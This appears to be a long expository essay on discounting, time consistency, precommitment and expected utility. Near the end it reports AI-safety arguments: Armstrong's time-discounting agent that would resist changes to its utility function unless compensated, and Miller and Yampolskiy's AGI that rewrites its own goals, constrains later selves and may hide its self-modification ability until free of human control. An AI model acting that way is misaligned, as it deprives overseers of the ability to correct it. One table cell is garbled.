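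An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 stops at step 3. Seen from step 1, stopping at steps 1 to 4 is worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832. When step 3 arrives the agent still agrees with its plan, since stopping is worth 0.75 and waiting one more step is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In general, it pays to wait one more step at step t only if

γ > 1 − 1/(t + 1)².

The right-hand side starts at 0.75 and rises towards 1, so every exponential discounter stops eventually. An agent with a γ below 0.75 stops at once, and one with a γ of 0.999 stops at step 31.

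The exponential discounter only has to compare the current step with the next one, because once waiting another step is no longer worthwhile, it never becomes worthwhile again. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of Thomas Ferguson's text on optimal stopping, calls problems with this feature monotone. The one-step comparison always finds a best time to stop if a monotone problem has a last step, but it can fail if there is no last step. The chapter mentions problems in which following the comparison means continuing forever and receiving nothing, which makes it "the worst of all stopping rules". One condition that helps to rule this out is that the payoffs for stopping later and later approach the payoff for never stopping, which is 0 here. The condition holds with γ = 0.9, because the payoffs for stopping approach 0. It fails without discounting, because they approach 1.

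Looking only one step ahead is therefore not enough to cause the failure. If the two-step agent gave the next step a weight of 0.9 instead of 1, it too would stop at step 3.

The undiscounted maximiser has no best policy, because stopping one step later always adds 1/((t + 1)(t + 2)) to the reward, while never stopping yields zero. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a version of the puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983, about a bottle of wine that keeps improving forever. If waiting has no drawback, it is always better to drink the wine tomorrow than today, but someone who always waits until tomorrow never drinks it.

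Unlike the two-step agent, the undiscounted maximiser never changes its ranking of the stopping times, but no stopping time ranks highest. The maximiser can get a reward as close to 1 as it likes, for instance 0.99 by stopping at step 99, only if it stops at a time that it knows is worse than another.

Switching to average reward per step, a common substitute for discounting, doesn't help. A single reward averages to zero over an endless future, so every policy scores the same as never stopping. More generally, Hutter points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that changing a finite number of rewards doesn't affect an infinite average, so an agent could behave in any way for its first thousand steps without lowering its score.

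A known last step solves the problem because it gives backward induction a starting point. If the undiscounted maximiser must stop by step 10 or get nothing, it will stop at step 10 if it gets that far. At every earlier step it prefers to wait, so it receives 10/11, or about 0.91.

### When a best policy exists

In a longer version of their paper, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, give a condition that guarantees a best policy. They assume that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Take the weights w₁, w₂, w₃, … that the agent gives to each date at some moment. For each date t, let M(t) be the most that any policy can be expected to collect from t onwards:

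M(t) = sup E[wₜrₜ + wₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …]

Here "sup" means the highest value over all policies, or the limit those values approach if none is highest. A best policy exists if M(t) shrinks to zero as t grows.

The undiscounted maximiser fails this test. For every date t, some policy stops after t and collects almost 1, so M(t) is always 1. The condition holds for the exponential discounter because the discounted value of even a reward of 1 at date t shrinks to zero as t grows.

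The 2011 paper set a weaker condition, that the expected rewards from date t onwards must shrink to zero as t grows under each policy taken separately. The undiscounted maximiser meets this condition, because a policy that stops at step 50 yields no reward after step 50 and a policy that never stops yields none at all. Yet no best policy exists, so the weaker condition doesn't guarantee one. The 2013 version fixes this by requiring the expected rewards to shrink to zero across all policies together.

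The proof treats policies as points in a space, where two policies are close together if they first differ at a late date. It has three steps:

1. With finitely many actions and observations, there are only finitely many ways to behave up to any given date. Any endless sequence of policies therefore contains a subsequence that settles down to some limiting policy. (Mathematicians call such a space compact.)
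2. Two policies that agree until date t can differ in value by at most M(t). If M(t) shrinks to zero, policies that are close together have nearly the same value, so value is a continuous function of the policy.
3. A continuous function on a compact space reaches its maximum somewhere, and the policy at that point is a best one.

The second step fails for the undiscounted maximiser. The policies "stop at step 10", "stop at step 100" and "stop at step 1,000" get closer to "never stop", because each agrees with it for longer than the last. Their values rise towards 1, but the value of "never stop" is 0.

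If no reward exceeds 1, weights with a finite total satisfy the condition in every environment, because the agent can't collect more from date t onwards than the sum of the weights from t onwards, and that sum shrinks to zero as t grows. Hyperbolic weights have an infinite total, so whether they satisfy the condition depends on the environment. They satisfy it here because the agent can collect only one reward, and the weight of a single reward shrinks to zero the later it arrives. They would not satisfy it in an environment that gave a reward of 1 at every step.

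### Which weights are time-consistent

The two-step agent fails because the weights it uses at step 2 conflict with those it used at step 1. Lattimore and Hutter work out exactly which weights avoid such conflicts. Write w(s, t) for the weight that the agent at step s gives to a reward at date t. An agent may have a completely different list of weights for each s, so its discounting can change with age. It is time-consistent if, in every environment that meets the existence condition, its weights at every step pick out the same best policies. The theorem is that this holds exactly when, for each step s, there is a positive number αₛ such that

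w(s, t) = αₛ × w(1, t) for every date t from s onwards.

The agent has one fixed list of date weights, and at any later moment it uses that list multiplied by a constant.

One direction of the proof follows from the fact that multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which option the agent chooses. An agent whose weights at different times are all rescalings of the same list therefore always agrees with its earlier plans.

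The proof in the other direction starts from weights that are not rescalings of one list and constructs an environment in which the agent changes its mind. In the first of two cases, some date has zero weight at one moment and positive weight at another. If the agent can choose between a reward of 1 on that date and no reward, it is indifferent when the weight is zero and prefers the reward when the weight is positive, so its set of best policies differs between the two moments. The two-step agent falls into this case because it gives date 3 no weight at step 1 and full weight at step 2.

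In the second case, the weight of some date t₂ relative to an earlier date t₁ differs between step 1 and step s. If the agent can choose between a reward of r at t₁ and a reward of 1 at t₂, with r halfway between the two relative weights, it changes its mind for the same reason as in the choice between 100 and 110 dollars.

Strotz's result that sliding weights must be exponential now takes only a few lines. Sliding weights depend only on the delay, so w(s, t) = D(t − s). By the theorem, the weights at step 2 must be a multiple of those at step 1:

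D(t − 2) = α₂ × D(t − 1) for every t from 2 onwards.

Each weight is therefore 1/α₂ times the one before it. With D(0) = 1, the weights are 1, 1/α₂, 1/α₂² and so on, which is exponential discounting with γ = 1/α₂.

The theorem also applies to groups. *A new class of problems in the calculus of variations* (Ekeland, Long and Zhou, 2015) points out that a society may not have a constant discount rate even if each of its members does. Take a couple with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 who average their weights. Their joint weights for delays of 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0.7 and 0.53, so the first step of delay multiplies the weight by 0.7 and the second by about 0.76. Although each partner alone would be time-consistent, the couple is not if they take the average afresh at each step. They could avoid this by averaging once, at the start, and assigning the resulting weights to fixed dates.

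Governments face the same choice. Craig Webb, an economist at the University of Manchester, compares the constant discount rates of public institutions in the United States with the declining rates of various European institutions. A declining schedule is time-consistent if the government ties it to calendar dates, but not if the government restarts the schedule at each review.

Uncertainty about one's lifespan can also make weights depend on both the date and the moment of choice, as in *Time consistent portfolio strategies for a general utility function* (2026), which studies investors. Suppose someone weights each date by the probability that they will live to see it. At 60, they have an 80% chance of reaching 70, a 60% chance of reaching 80 and a 20% chance of reaching 90. If they reach 70, their chances of reaching 80 and 90 rise to 75% and 25%. Age 90 still counts a third as much as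 age 80, because survival rescales all the remaining weights by the same factor. The person therefore has no reason to change plans merely because they have survived, even though the weights aren't exponential.

### Comparing the weights

The table below compares seven kinds of weights. The last column shows how the agent behaves when the reward for stopping is t/(t + 1).

| Kind of weights | Weight at step s of a reward at date t | Time-consistent? | Finite total? | Result |
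|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant horizon of two steps | 1 if t is s or s + 1, otherwise 0 | Yes or no: no | Yes | Never stops, gets 0 |
| Fixed lifetime of ten steps | 1 if t is 10 or less, otherwise 0 | Yes | Yes | Stops at step 10, gets 0.91 |
| Exponential | 0.9^(t − s) | Yes | Yes | Stops at step 3, gets 0.75 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + 0.07(t − s)) | No | No | Plans to stop at step 4, stops at step 3, gets 0.75 |
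| Power | 1/t² | Yes | Yes | Stops at step 1, gets 0.5 |
| Exponential, with a factor that rises with age | γₛ^(t − s) | No | Yes | Can wait forever and get 0 |
| Undiscounted | 1 | Yes | No | Has no best policy |

A constant horizon and a fixed lifetime look alike at step 1, since both count a limited number of steps in full. But the fixed lifetime always ends on the same date, while the constant horizon moves ahead with the agent. A fixed lifetime has the drawback that someone has to know it in advance. Constant horizons are common in game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter think these programs seldom run into serious trouble, presumably because few strategic games reward delay in this way.

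Time inconsistency can also be almost harmless. The hyperbolic discounter in the table plans at step 1 to stop at step 4, which it values at 0.661. At step 3 it finds 0.75 now slightly better than 0.8 one step later, which it values at 0.748, and stops early. At step 1 it valued that outcome at 0.658, so by its original standard the change of mind costs about half of one percent. (Lattimore and Hutter also prove a general bound on such losses.)

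Some age-dependent weights satisfy the theorem's condition and others don't. Lattimore and Hutter want to allow them because people seem to look further ahead as they grow up. Children plan a few months or years ahead, while adults also think about retirement. One way to model this is to let the agent discount exponentially at every step, with a factor that depends on the step. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies such agents and notes that they pursue a different objective at each step.

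Such an agent can do as badly as the two-step agent. Suppose its discount factor is 0.84 at step 1, 0.92 at step 2, 0.95 at step 3 and 0.97 at step 4. At step 1, stopping immediately is worth 0.5 to the agent, waiting until step 2 is worth 0.56 and waiting until step 3 is worth 0.53, so it plans to stop at step 2. At step 2, its higher discount factor makes it prefer to stop at step 3, and at step 3 it prefers step 4. If its discount factor keeps rising quickly enough, it never stops, even though it discounts exponentially at every step.

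Power weights such as 1/t², like Hutter's 1/(n(n + 1)), make an agent more far-sighted with age without causing reversals. If the game begins at date 1, the agent stops immediately, because date 2 counts a quarter as much as date 1. If it begins at date 101, the agent waits until the seventh step, because neighbouring dates have nearly equal weights.

A growing horizon can also help an agent learn. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. An exponential discounter eventually has no reason to keep experimenting, because the benefits of learning more would come too late to matter. It may settle permanently on a worse machine, and its losses then grow in proportion to the number of plays. Under certain conditions, an agent with a more far-sighted discount function avoids this.

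Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested several kinds of weights in a simulation. At each step, the agent could take 4 points at once or move along a six-step route with 1,000 points at the end. At one setting of k, a hyperbolic agent planned at all 200 steps to take one more small reward and then start the route, so it never started. It finished with 792 points, compared with 33,000 for agents that followed the route throughout. An agent with power weights took the small rewards for about 100 steps, then started the route and finished with 15,412 points.

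Both patterns match the theory, but the weights alone can't explain them. By the formulas printed in the paper, both agents should prefer 1,000 points six steps away to the small rewards from the start. A prize of 80 points, by contrast, would tempt a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 to procrastinate. Counting one prize, setting out at once is worth 80/6 = 13.3, while taking 4 points first is worth 4 + 80/7 = 15.4.

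### Weights on the past

The theorem covers only dates from the present onwards. Lattimore and Hutter call the weights on earlier dates "unimportant", because an agent can't change past rewards. In *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines an agent that thinks it might be able to. The agent discounts by 10% a year and gives time travel a probability of 0.1%. After about 70 years, a reward in the current year has roughly 0.1% of the weight of a reward in year 0. From then on, the agent's best action is to search for a way back to year 0 and collect its rewards there.

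The agent is time-consistent. In year 0 it wants its later self to search, and its later self agrees when the time comes. If its weights also keep growing for dates before year 0, it should start searching at once, since even a tiny chance of reaching the distant past would outweigh anything it could do now. Armstrong adds that some proposed designs for artificial agents discount by 90% a second. At that rate, a reward loses 99.9% of its weight in three seconds.

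Readers of the post objected that the probability was too high. One put it hundreds of orders of magnitude lower. Another pointed out that the relevant figure is the chance that the agent's own search makes the difference, which is smaller than the chance that time travel is possible. A lower probability delays the search but doesn't rule it out, because the weight the agent gives to the past grows exponentially. At a discount rate of 10% a year, dividing the probability by 10^100 delays the search by about 2,400 years.

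Armstrong's fix is to keep changing the agent's utility function so that the past never carries much weight. At each adjustment, the designer either sets the weights on past dates to zero or makes them shrink with distance into the past, as they do with distance into the future. The weights on future dates don't change, so the agent's ordinary plans remain consistent.

However, the agent would lose expected utility from each change, so it would have a reason to resist. Armstrong therefore proposes compensating the agent for the lost utility. Suppose that in year 80 the agent can either collect a reward of 1 or spend the year on a search with a 0.1% chance of bringing it a reward of 1 in year 0. With a discount rate of 10%, it values the search at 0.001 × 1.1^80 = 2.05 in year 80, so a designer who waits until then must compensate it with 1.05 for giving up its interest in the past. In year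 10, the same change would require compensation of only about 0.0013, which favours making adjustments early and often.

Even with compensation, the agent could create other agents to research time travel and return to the present with extra resources, which would raise its utility now. To make this less attractive, Armstrong suggests limiting how much utility the agent can have at any one time, with the designer raising the limit as time passes. But while a limit applies, the agent also has no reason to pursue ordinary gains beyond it.

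## An agent that foresees its own change of mind

The two-step agent that kept waiting for a larger reward believed at every step that it would stop at the next one. An agent that knows how its weights will change can predict what it will do and take that into account. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate this with a three-step decision problem.

At step 1, the agent can take a reward of 4 and stop, or take 1 and go on to step 2. At step 2, it can take 3 and stop, or take 1 and wait for a reward of 3 at step 3. When it chooses at step 1, it gives rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 weights of 2, 1 and 2. When it chooses at step 2, it gives rewards at steps 2 and 3 weights of 3 and 1. Because the weights change between steps, it is convenient to treat the agent at each step as a separate self.

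| Course of action | Rewards | Value to the first self | Value to the second self, from step 2 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Go on, then take the 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Go on, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first self would most like to go on and then wait. But the second self makes the choice at step 2, and it prefers to take the 3.

### Three ways to choose

A naive agent runs this procedure at every step:

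1. Find the policy with the highest value under the present weights, assuming that later selves will carry it out.
2. Take the action that this policy names for the present step.
3. At the next step, discard the policy and start again.

The agent continues at step 1 because it expects 9. At step 2 it finds a new best policy, takes the 3 and ends up with an outcome it had valued at 5 at step 1.

A sophisticated agent works backwards:

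1. Go to the last step. For every history that could lead there, find the action that the self at that step would choose by its own weights.
2. Go back one step. For every history, find the action that the self at that step would choose, given the later choices already found.
3. Repeat until the present, then take the action found there.

The agent predicts that its second self would take the 3, so going on is worth only 5 to its first self. It stops and gets 8. The grower used the same backward induction but could carry a single number back from each step to the one before, whereas a sophisticated agent has to carry back the whole stream of rewards, because each self values the stream differently.

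A resolute agent plans only once:

1. At the first step, find the best policy under the weights of that moment and store it.
2. At every later step, look up the action that the stored policy names for the present history, and take it.

It goes on, waits and gets 9, even though its second self would rather take the 3.

If the weights are time-consistent, all three procedures lead to outcomes of the same value. In *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Panaccione (2009) report an experiment on how people handle a given sum of money over several decisions. They classified most of their subjects as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated and rather few as naive or myopic.

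Foresight protects an agent against the trader who swapped tickets for 100 and 110 dollars. A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter refuses the first swap because it foresees that the two swaps together would leave it with 90 dollars on day 30. Even before subtracting the first fee, those 90 dollars are worth only 10.59 dollars to it on day 0, compared with 11.76 for its original ticket.

Foresight can also make an agent worse off. Suppose an agent can collect one prize, which is worth 6 at step 1, 9 at step 2, 14 at step 3 and 24 at step 4. At every step, it counts an immediate reward in full and any later reward at half. A naive agent waits at steps 1 and 2 because it expects to collect the 24, which it counts as 12, but at step 3 it takes the 14. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would take the 14 at step 3. At step 2 it would therefore compare 9 with half of 14, and take the 9. At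 step 1 it compares 6 with half of 9, and takes the 6. The naive agent does better even by the weights used at step 1, since its 14 counts as 7 and the sophisticated agent's 6 counts as 6. Tyson (2007) notes in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* that the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin have studied such premature action under the name "preproperation", the opposite of procrastination.

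### What a binding device is worth

In the three-step problem, the agent could also reach 9 by taking the choice away from its second self. Strotz called this precommitment and opened his paper with a line from the *Odyssey* about binding someone tightly. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens sing without sailing into danger, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and resist his attempts to get free (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dynamic Choice*, 2007).

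A sophisticated agent needs no new procedure to use such a device. Binding itself is one more action in the decision tree, and the agent takes it if the result is better. At any moment, the device is worth

(value of the best policy) − (value of the best policy that later selves would carry out),

with both values calculated from the present weights. Here that is 9 − 8 = 1. Since the first self gives step 1 a weight of 2, it would pay up to half a unit of reward at once. It would pay up to a whole unit if the payment fell at step 2, which has a weight of 1. A naive agent would gain far more from the device, 9 instead of 5, but it would pay nothing because it already expects 9. An exponential discounter has no use for the device, because its later selves will carry out its best policy anyway.

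The device can also be a penalty. The second self prefers taking the 3 by a margin of 9 − 6 = 3, and it gives rewards at step 2 a weight of 3, so a fine of slightly more than 1 unit at that step makes it wait. The agent then never incurs the fine, so the first self loses nothing by threatening it. Likewise, the second self would give up as much as 1 unit to escape from a lock, so opening the lock must require giving up more than that.

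Suppose a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.25 can choose between 100 dollars on day 30 and 110 dollars on day 31. On day 0, it would pay up to 81 cents to commit itself to waiting for the larger payment. The amount it would pay peaks at 95 cents on days 13 and 14, then falls to zero by day 24. On day 30, it would pay up to 12 dollars to undo the commitment.

Strotz found binding devices throughout ordinary life. He had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, forgoing interest he could have used, and he thought joining the army was perhaps the strongest device open to most people, with the possible exception of marriage. Laibson later took people's large holdings of assets that are hard to sell, such as houses and pensions, as evidence that they want to restrict their own future choices. Tyson finds some truth in this but suggests that many retirement plans are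 better understood as incentives that employers and governments designed to influence other people's behaviour. If so, taking part in one doesn't show that a person foresees a change of mind.

Strotz thought uncertainty explained why people don't bind themselves more often. People will also pay to keep their options open. Suppose the final reward of 3 in the three-step problem fails to arrive with probability q, and the agent learns at step 2 whether it will. A device that forces the agent to wait regardless is worth 9 − 6q to the first self, which beats stopping only if q is below one sixth. A resolute agent can plan to take the 3 if the news is bad and wait otherwise. This plan is worth 9 − 4q, which beats stopping if q is below one quarter.

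### Consistent planning

An agent that can't bind itself has to choose among the plans it will actually carry out. Strotz called this consistent planning and believed it had a simple solution, which was for the agent to replace its true weights with exponential ones that always fall at the rate its true weights fall at zero delay. Hyperbolic weights with k = 0.25 a day initially fall at a rate of 25% a day, so this agent would use e^(−0.25t) for every delay t, which gives a daily discount factor of about 0.78.

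According to Tyson, economists soon found the solution defective, beginning with Robert Pollak in 1968. Strotz's derivation lets each self rearrange consumption only within its own brief moment and fixes the total it leaves to later selves. But a planner also chooses that total, and the choice depends on how later selves will divide it.

In a three-day version of the problem, an agent has 33 units of food, and the utility of each day's food is the logarithm of the amount. The weights for delays of 0, 1 and 2 days are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. On day 2, the agent will eat two thirds of whatever remains. Foreseeing this, it does best to eat 18 units on day 1, which leaves 10 for day 2 and 5 for day 3. An agent following Strotz's rule, with a constant discount factor of 1/2, would eat 18.9, 9.4 and 4.7 units on the three days.

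A naive agent with the same weights plans on day 1 to eat 18, 9 and 6, but it also ends up eating 18, 10 and 5. With logarithmic utility, an observer who sees only what the agent eats can't tell whether it is naive or sophisticated. Tyson complains that applied economists have nevertheless treated sophistication as the standard assumption with little argument, partly because Laibson described it as standard practice in 1997.

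### A game among successive selves

Economists after Strotz treated consistent planning as a game, and Lattimore and Hutter extend this approach to environments with chance events and no last step. The game has one player for each time step, who chooses only the action at that step. Each player wants to maximise the weighted sum of rewards, using its own weights.

A policy is subgame-perfect if, after any history, no self could do better by its own weights by changing only its own action while every other self keeps to the policy. In the three-step problem, the only such policy is for the agent to stop at step 1 and, if it reaches step 2, to take the 3. The definition covers step 2 even though the agent never gets there under this policy. The resolute agent's policy is not subgame-perfect because the second self could do better by taking the 3.

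Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one subgame-perfect policy exists if the conditions that guarantee a best policy hold for every self. Their proof has three steps:

1. Cut the game off at some date n by setting all later rewards to zero. The game now has an end, so backward induction yields a subgame-perfect policy.
2. Do this for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The space of policies is compact, as in the proof that a best policy exists, so some subsequence of these policies settles down to a limiting policy.
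3. Suppose some self could gain by departing from the limiting policy. It could then gain almost as much in a game with a late enough cut-off, because the two policies agree for a long time and the missing rewards hardly matter. But in that game no self can gain anything. The limiting policy is therefore subgame-perfect in the original game.

The undiscounted maximiser shows why distant rewards must again become negligible uniformly across all policies. When the reward for stopping keeps growing towards 1, this agent has no subgame-perfect policy. Under a policy where infinitely many of its selves stop, each of those selves would rather wait for the next one. If only finitely many stop, any self after the last of them would get nothing by waiting and would rather stop.

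The two-step agent in the same environment has two subgame-perfect policies. It counts only rewards at the present step and the next one. If it expects its next self to stop, it waits for the larger reward. If it expects its next self to wait, it stops, because any later reward is outside its horizon. Stopping and waiting must therefore alternate. The agent can stop at every odd step, which gives it 1/2 at step 1, or at every even step, which gives it 2/3 at step 2.

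A distant deadline can determine which of the two policies the agent follows. If the last chance to stop is at step 1,000, backward induction gives the policy that stops at even steps, so the agent waits at step 1. If the last chance is at step 1,001, the agent stops immediately. The cut-off policies therefore alternate forever as n increases, which is why the second step of the proof needs a subsequence.

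Lattimore and Hutter suggest that, when there is no deadline, the first self should choose the even policy, because it moves first and prefers 2/3 to 1/2. But at step 2 the agent could use the same reasoning to switch to the odd policy, which would bring it 3/4 at step 3. If every self can choose between the policies in this way, the agent waits forever, like its naive counterpart. So a subgame-perfect agent may still fail to carry out its plan.

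Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argues partly for this reason that consistent planning requires a stricter condition than subgame-perfectness. He connects this condition with renegotiation-proofness, the requirement that a group should never want to replace its agreement with another. Ekeland and Lazrak (2006), in *Being serious about non-commitment*, find a related problem in continuous time, where a discount rate that isn't constant can leave the long-run steady state undetermined. Lattimore and Hutter see the lack of a unique answer as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

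### Why the sophisticated agent may have no single utility function

Strotz's solution would have made a sophisticated agent behave like an exponential discounter. But Lattimore and Hutter prove that a sophisticated agent's policy need not maximise any single discounted sum. In their example, a chance event leads with equal probability to one of two versions of the three-step problem. The first version is the original. In the second, the reward for finishing at step 2 is 1 instead of 3.

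In the original version, the sophisticated agent stops at once. In the other version, finishing at step 2 is worth only 3 to the second self, while waiting is still worth 6. The first self can rely on the second self to wait, so the first self goes on and gets 9.

The agent can obtain the reward streams 4, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 3 in both versions. It chooses 4, 0, 0 in one and 1, 1, 3 in the other, because an outcome that it never receives has become less attractive. An agent with one fixed set of weights would rank the two streams the same way each time. It could match the sophisticated agent's behaviour only if it were exactly indifferent between them. (Reducing the final reward in the second version from 3 to 2.9 rules out even this, unless all the weights are zero.)

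The same argument applies to an expected utility maximiser with any utility function over reward streams.

### The dispute over resolute choice

The resolute agent gets 9 without paying for a binding device, and its behaviour maximises a single utility function, that of its first self. The philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier argue that choosing this way can be rational. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen remarks that Strotz's technical analysis deals mostly with one special case, in which an agent overvalues the near future. He intends resolute choice to apply more widely, including to choices under risk.

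McClennen treats the selves as partners who can all gain from cooperating. The first self values the resolute outcome at 9 and the sophisticated outcome, in which the agent stops at once, at 8. The second self gets 6 from step 2 onwards if the agent is resolute and nothing if it stops. If the second self also cares about the reward at step 1, it still prefers the resolute outcome as long as it gives that reward a weight below 2.

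Gauthier counts an action as rational if it follows from the way of deliberating that serves the agent best. His argument starts from David Hume's case of two farmers whose crops ripen at different times. Each would benefit from the other's help. But the farmer whose crop ripens first would have no reason to return the favour, and the other farmer, foreseeing this, doesn't help. Farmers who keep sincere promises do better, because other people will help them. Gauthier's rule is to keep a promise or resolution unless doing so would leave the agent worse off than if it had never made one. The second self passes this test, since without a resolution the agent would have stopped at step 1.

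The usual objection is that a rational agent acts on its current preferences. Strotz held that it isn't rational to follow a plan just because it used to be optimal. The second self prefers to take the 3, and it can do so without losing the 1 it received for going on.

Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, develops this objection using an example with the same structure as the three-step problem. A person plans to watch one episode of a television series during a coffee break, and prefers that to watching none or two. After the first episode, they would rather watch a second. A sophisticated viewer foresees this and so watches none.

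Thoma replies to Gauthier that the farmers want the same things throughout, which provides a fixed standard for judging ways of deliberating. The viewer's preferences change, so after the first episode, the way of deliberating that best satisfies the new preferences is one that leads to watching a second. Gauthier later pointed out that people who are tempted now still want to resist similar temptations in future. But Thoma observes that such a person would most prefer a rule that allows just this one exception.

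She replies to McClennen by asking who is supposed to be cooperating. If the selves are separate agents, the second never agreed to anything. It is like a farmer who returns from a break to find that a neighbour has harvested half the field unasked and expects help in return. If there is only one agent, it has changed its mind, and there is no point in keeping an agreement to help someone who no longer wants the help.

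Thoma suggests that people can still have reason to resist temptation, because their preferences at a given moment can misrepresent what they care about. If a person's underlying concerns favour watching one episode throughout, they should stop after one for that reason, and need no special theory of resolute choice. The later preference may also be the more accurate one. Thoma cites Chrisoula Andreou's example of a woman who resolves not to have an epidural but asks for one during labour.

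For a person, this is a persuasive way to separate temptation from a real change of mind. It doesn't help the agent in the three-step problem, which has no concerns beyond its weights. Keeping the plan is a mistake by the second self's weights, even though being an agent that keeps it is better by the first self's. Anyone choosing a procedure at step 1 would therefore choose the resolute one, but this gives the second self no reason of its own to follow it.

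In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) says that a theory of rationality should help agents succeed, and he objects to theories that judge every action from the present. In one of his cases, a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay afterwards. Once safe, the traveller gains nothing by paying, so a traveller known to act only on present advantage stays stranded because of how they will choose later. Defenders of the usual theory reply that such travellers suffer only because they can't bind themselves to pay. Greene answers that one could just as well blame their lack of charm, since a charming traveller would also get a ride.

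Greene also finds a gap in McClennen's theory. An agent that didn't know about the prediction in advance could not have made a resolution, so it has none to keep. Greene proposes that agents should follow the plan that would have been best at the beginning, whether or not they made that plan. This works for the traveller, who wants the same things before and after the rescue. For an agent whose weights change, the proposal also requires a reason why the earliest weights should determine the plan.

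Strotz doubted that there was a correct way to decide which of a person's successive selves should prevail. He compared them to brothers who take turns controlling the family estate, and thought that weighing their utilities against each other raises the same problem as weighing the utilities of different people. In practice, he suggested trusting people's judgement about how to divide resources between future dates, as long as none of the dates is near. By that standard, the first self's plan has only partial authority, because it also weighs a reward that the first self is about to receive.

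Other philosophers look for a middle position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Bratman's view that agents should normally keep a plan if they would later regret abandoning it. More recently, Bratman suggests that there may be rational pressure to change the present preference, which would remove the need to act against it. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans are essential. Someone who is surfing the web instead of writing a memo has to stop at some point, but they needn't choose that point in advance.

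In a thought experiment by Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of illness, and the money arrives before the time to drink it. Gauthier and McClennen, who defend resolute choice, accept that someone who did well to form the intention should then drink the toxin. Many philosophers consider this a reason to reject their view.

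### An artificial agent that can rewrite itself

People can't easily change how they discount the future, but a program might be able to. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) consider an artificial general intelligence that foresees its own changes of mind. They argue that it would regard its future selves as other agents with different aims, and would try to constrain or alter them.

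In one example, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per day will have to choose between a reward of 16 on Tuesday and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values them at 8 and 10, so it prefers the later reward, but on Tuesday it will value them at 16 and 15 and prefer the earlier one.

On Monday, the agent could change its discount function from 1/(1 + t) to 1/(1 + t + m), where t is the delay in days and m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday m is 1, so the two sums are still worth 8 and 10, and the agent waits. After the change, the weight on each date stays fixed instead of rising as the date approaches. On Monday, the change is worth 10 − 8 = 2 to the agent, as much as a device that forces it to wait.

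AI researchers often expect an advanced agent to protect its utility function, because with different goals it would do less to achieve its present ones. Here the same motive leads the agent to rewrite its utility function, because its preferences would otherwise change as time passed.

Miller and Yampolskiy list several reasons why the agent might not change its utility function. Its designers may have prevented such changes, or the agent may place a negative value on making them. It may hide its ability to modify itself until it is no longer under human control. It may also be in such a hurry to acquire resources that it would not accept a delay of even a few nanoseconds.

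Alternatively, the agent could bind its later self in other ways, for example by reducing the later self's intelligence, resources or access to information. The later self would then know that its predecessor was better at making decisions, and might follow the old plan to avoid a serious error. But this would work badly if the later self faced situations that the plan didn't cover.

Miller and Yampolskiy also claim that if an agent's utility function emerged unpredictably, it would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. This is the weakest part of their argument. We can't count the possible discount functions to work out how likely a development process is to produce each one, and an agent might not discount by delay at all. Their prediction also requires the agent to foresee its change of mind, since a naive agent would see nothing to fix.

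Even the rewritten function may leave a loophole, because it depends on a measure of elapsed time. According to relativity, a clock runs slow relative to others if it moves at close to the speed of light or sits near a black hole. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that a partially constrained later self might travel to change how much time had passed for it, so the earlier self would have to plan for that too.

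## The Allais choice made in two steps and the arguments for expected utility

The hyperbolic discounter abandons plans because it re-centres its weights as time passes. An agent that gives every date the same weight can also abandon a plan if it doesn't weigh outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. The usual example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 described two choices between lotteries for large sums of money. Many people choose in a way that no expected utility maximiser could. One of the main arguments against choosing this way is that these people would change their minds partway through a decision.

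### The axioms behind expected utility

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from four axioms about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery.

- **Completeness:** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** If the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
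- **Independence:** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise to one that gives Y with probability p and Z otherwise, for any p above zero.
- **Continuity:** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives an example of preferences that violate continuity. Someone prefers two candy bars to one, but won't accept any chance of sudden death, however small, to get the second bar.

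An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when some utility function makes it prefer whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its unit and zero point. With finitely many outcomes, one can build it in three steps:

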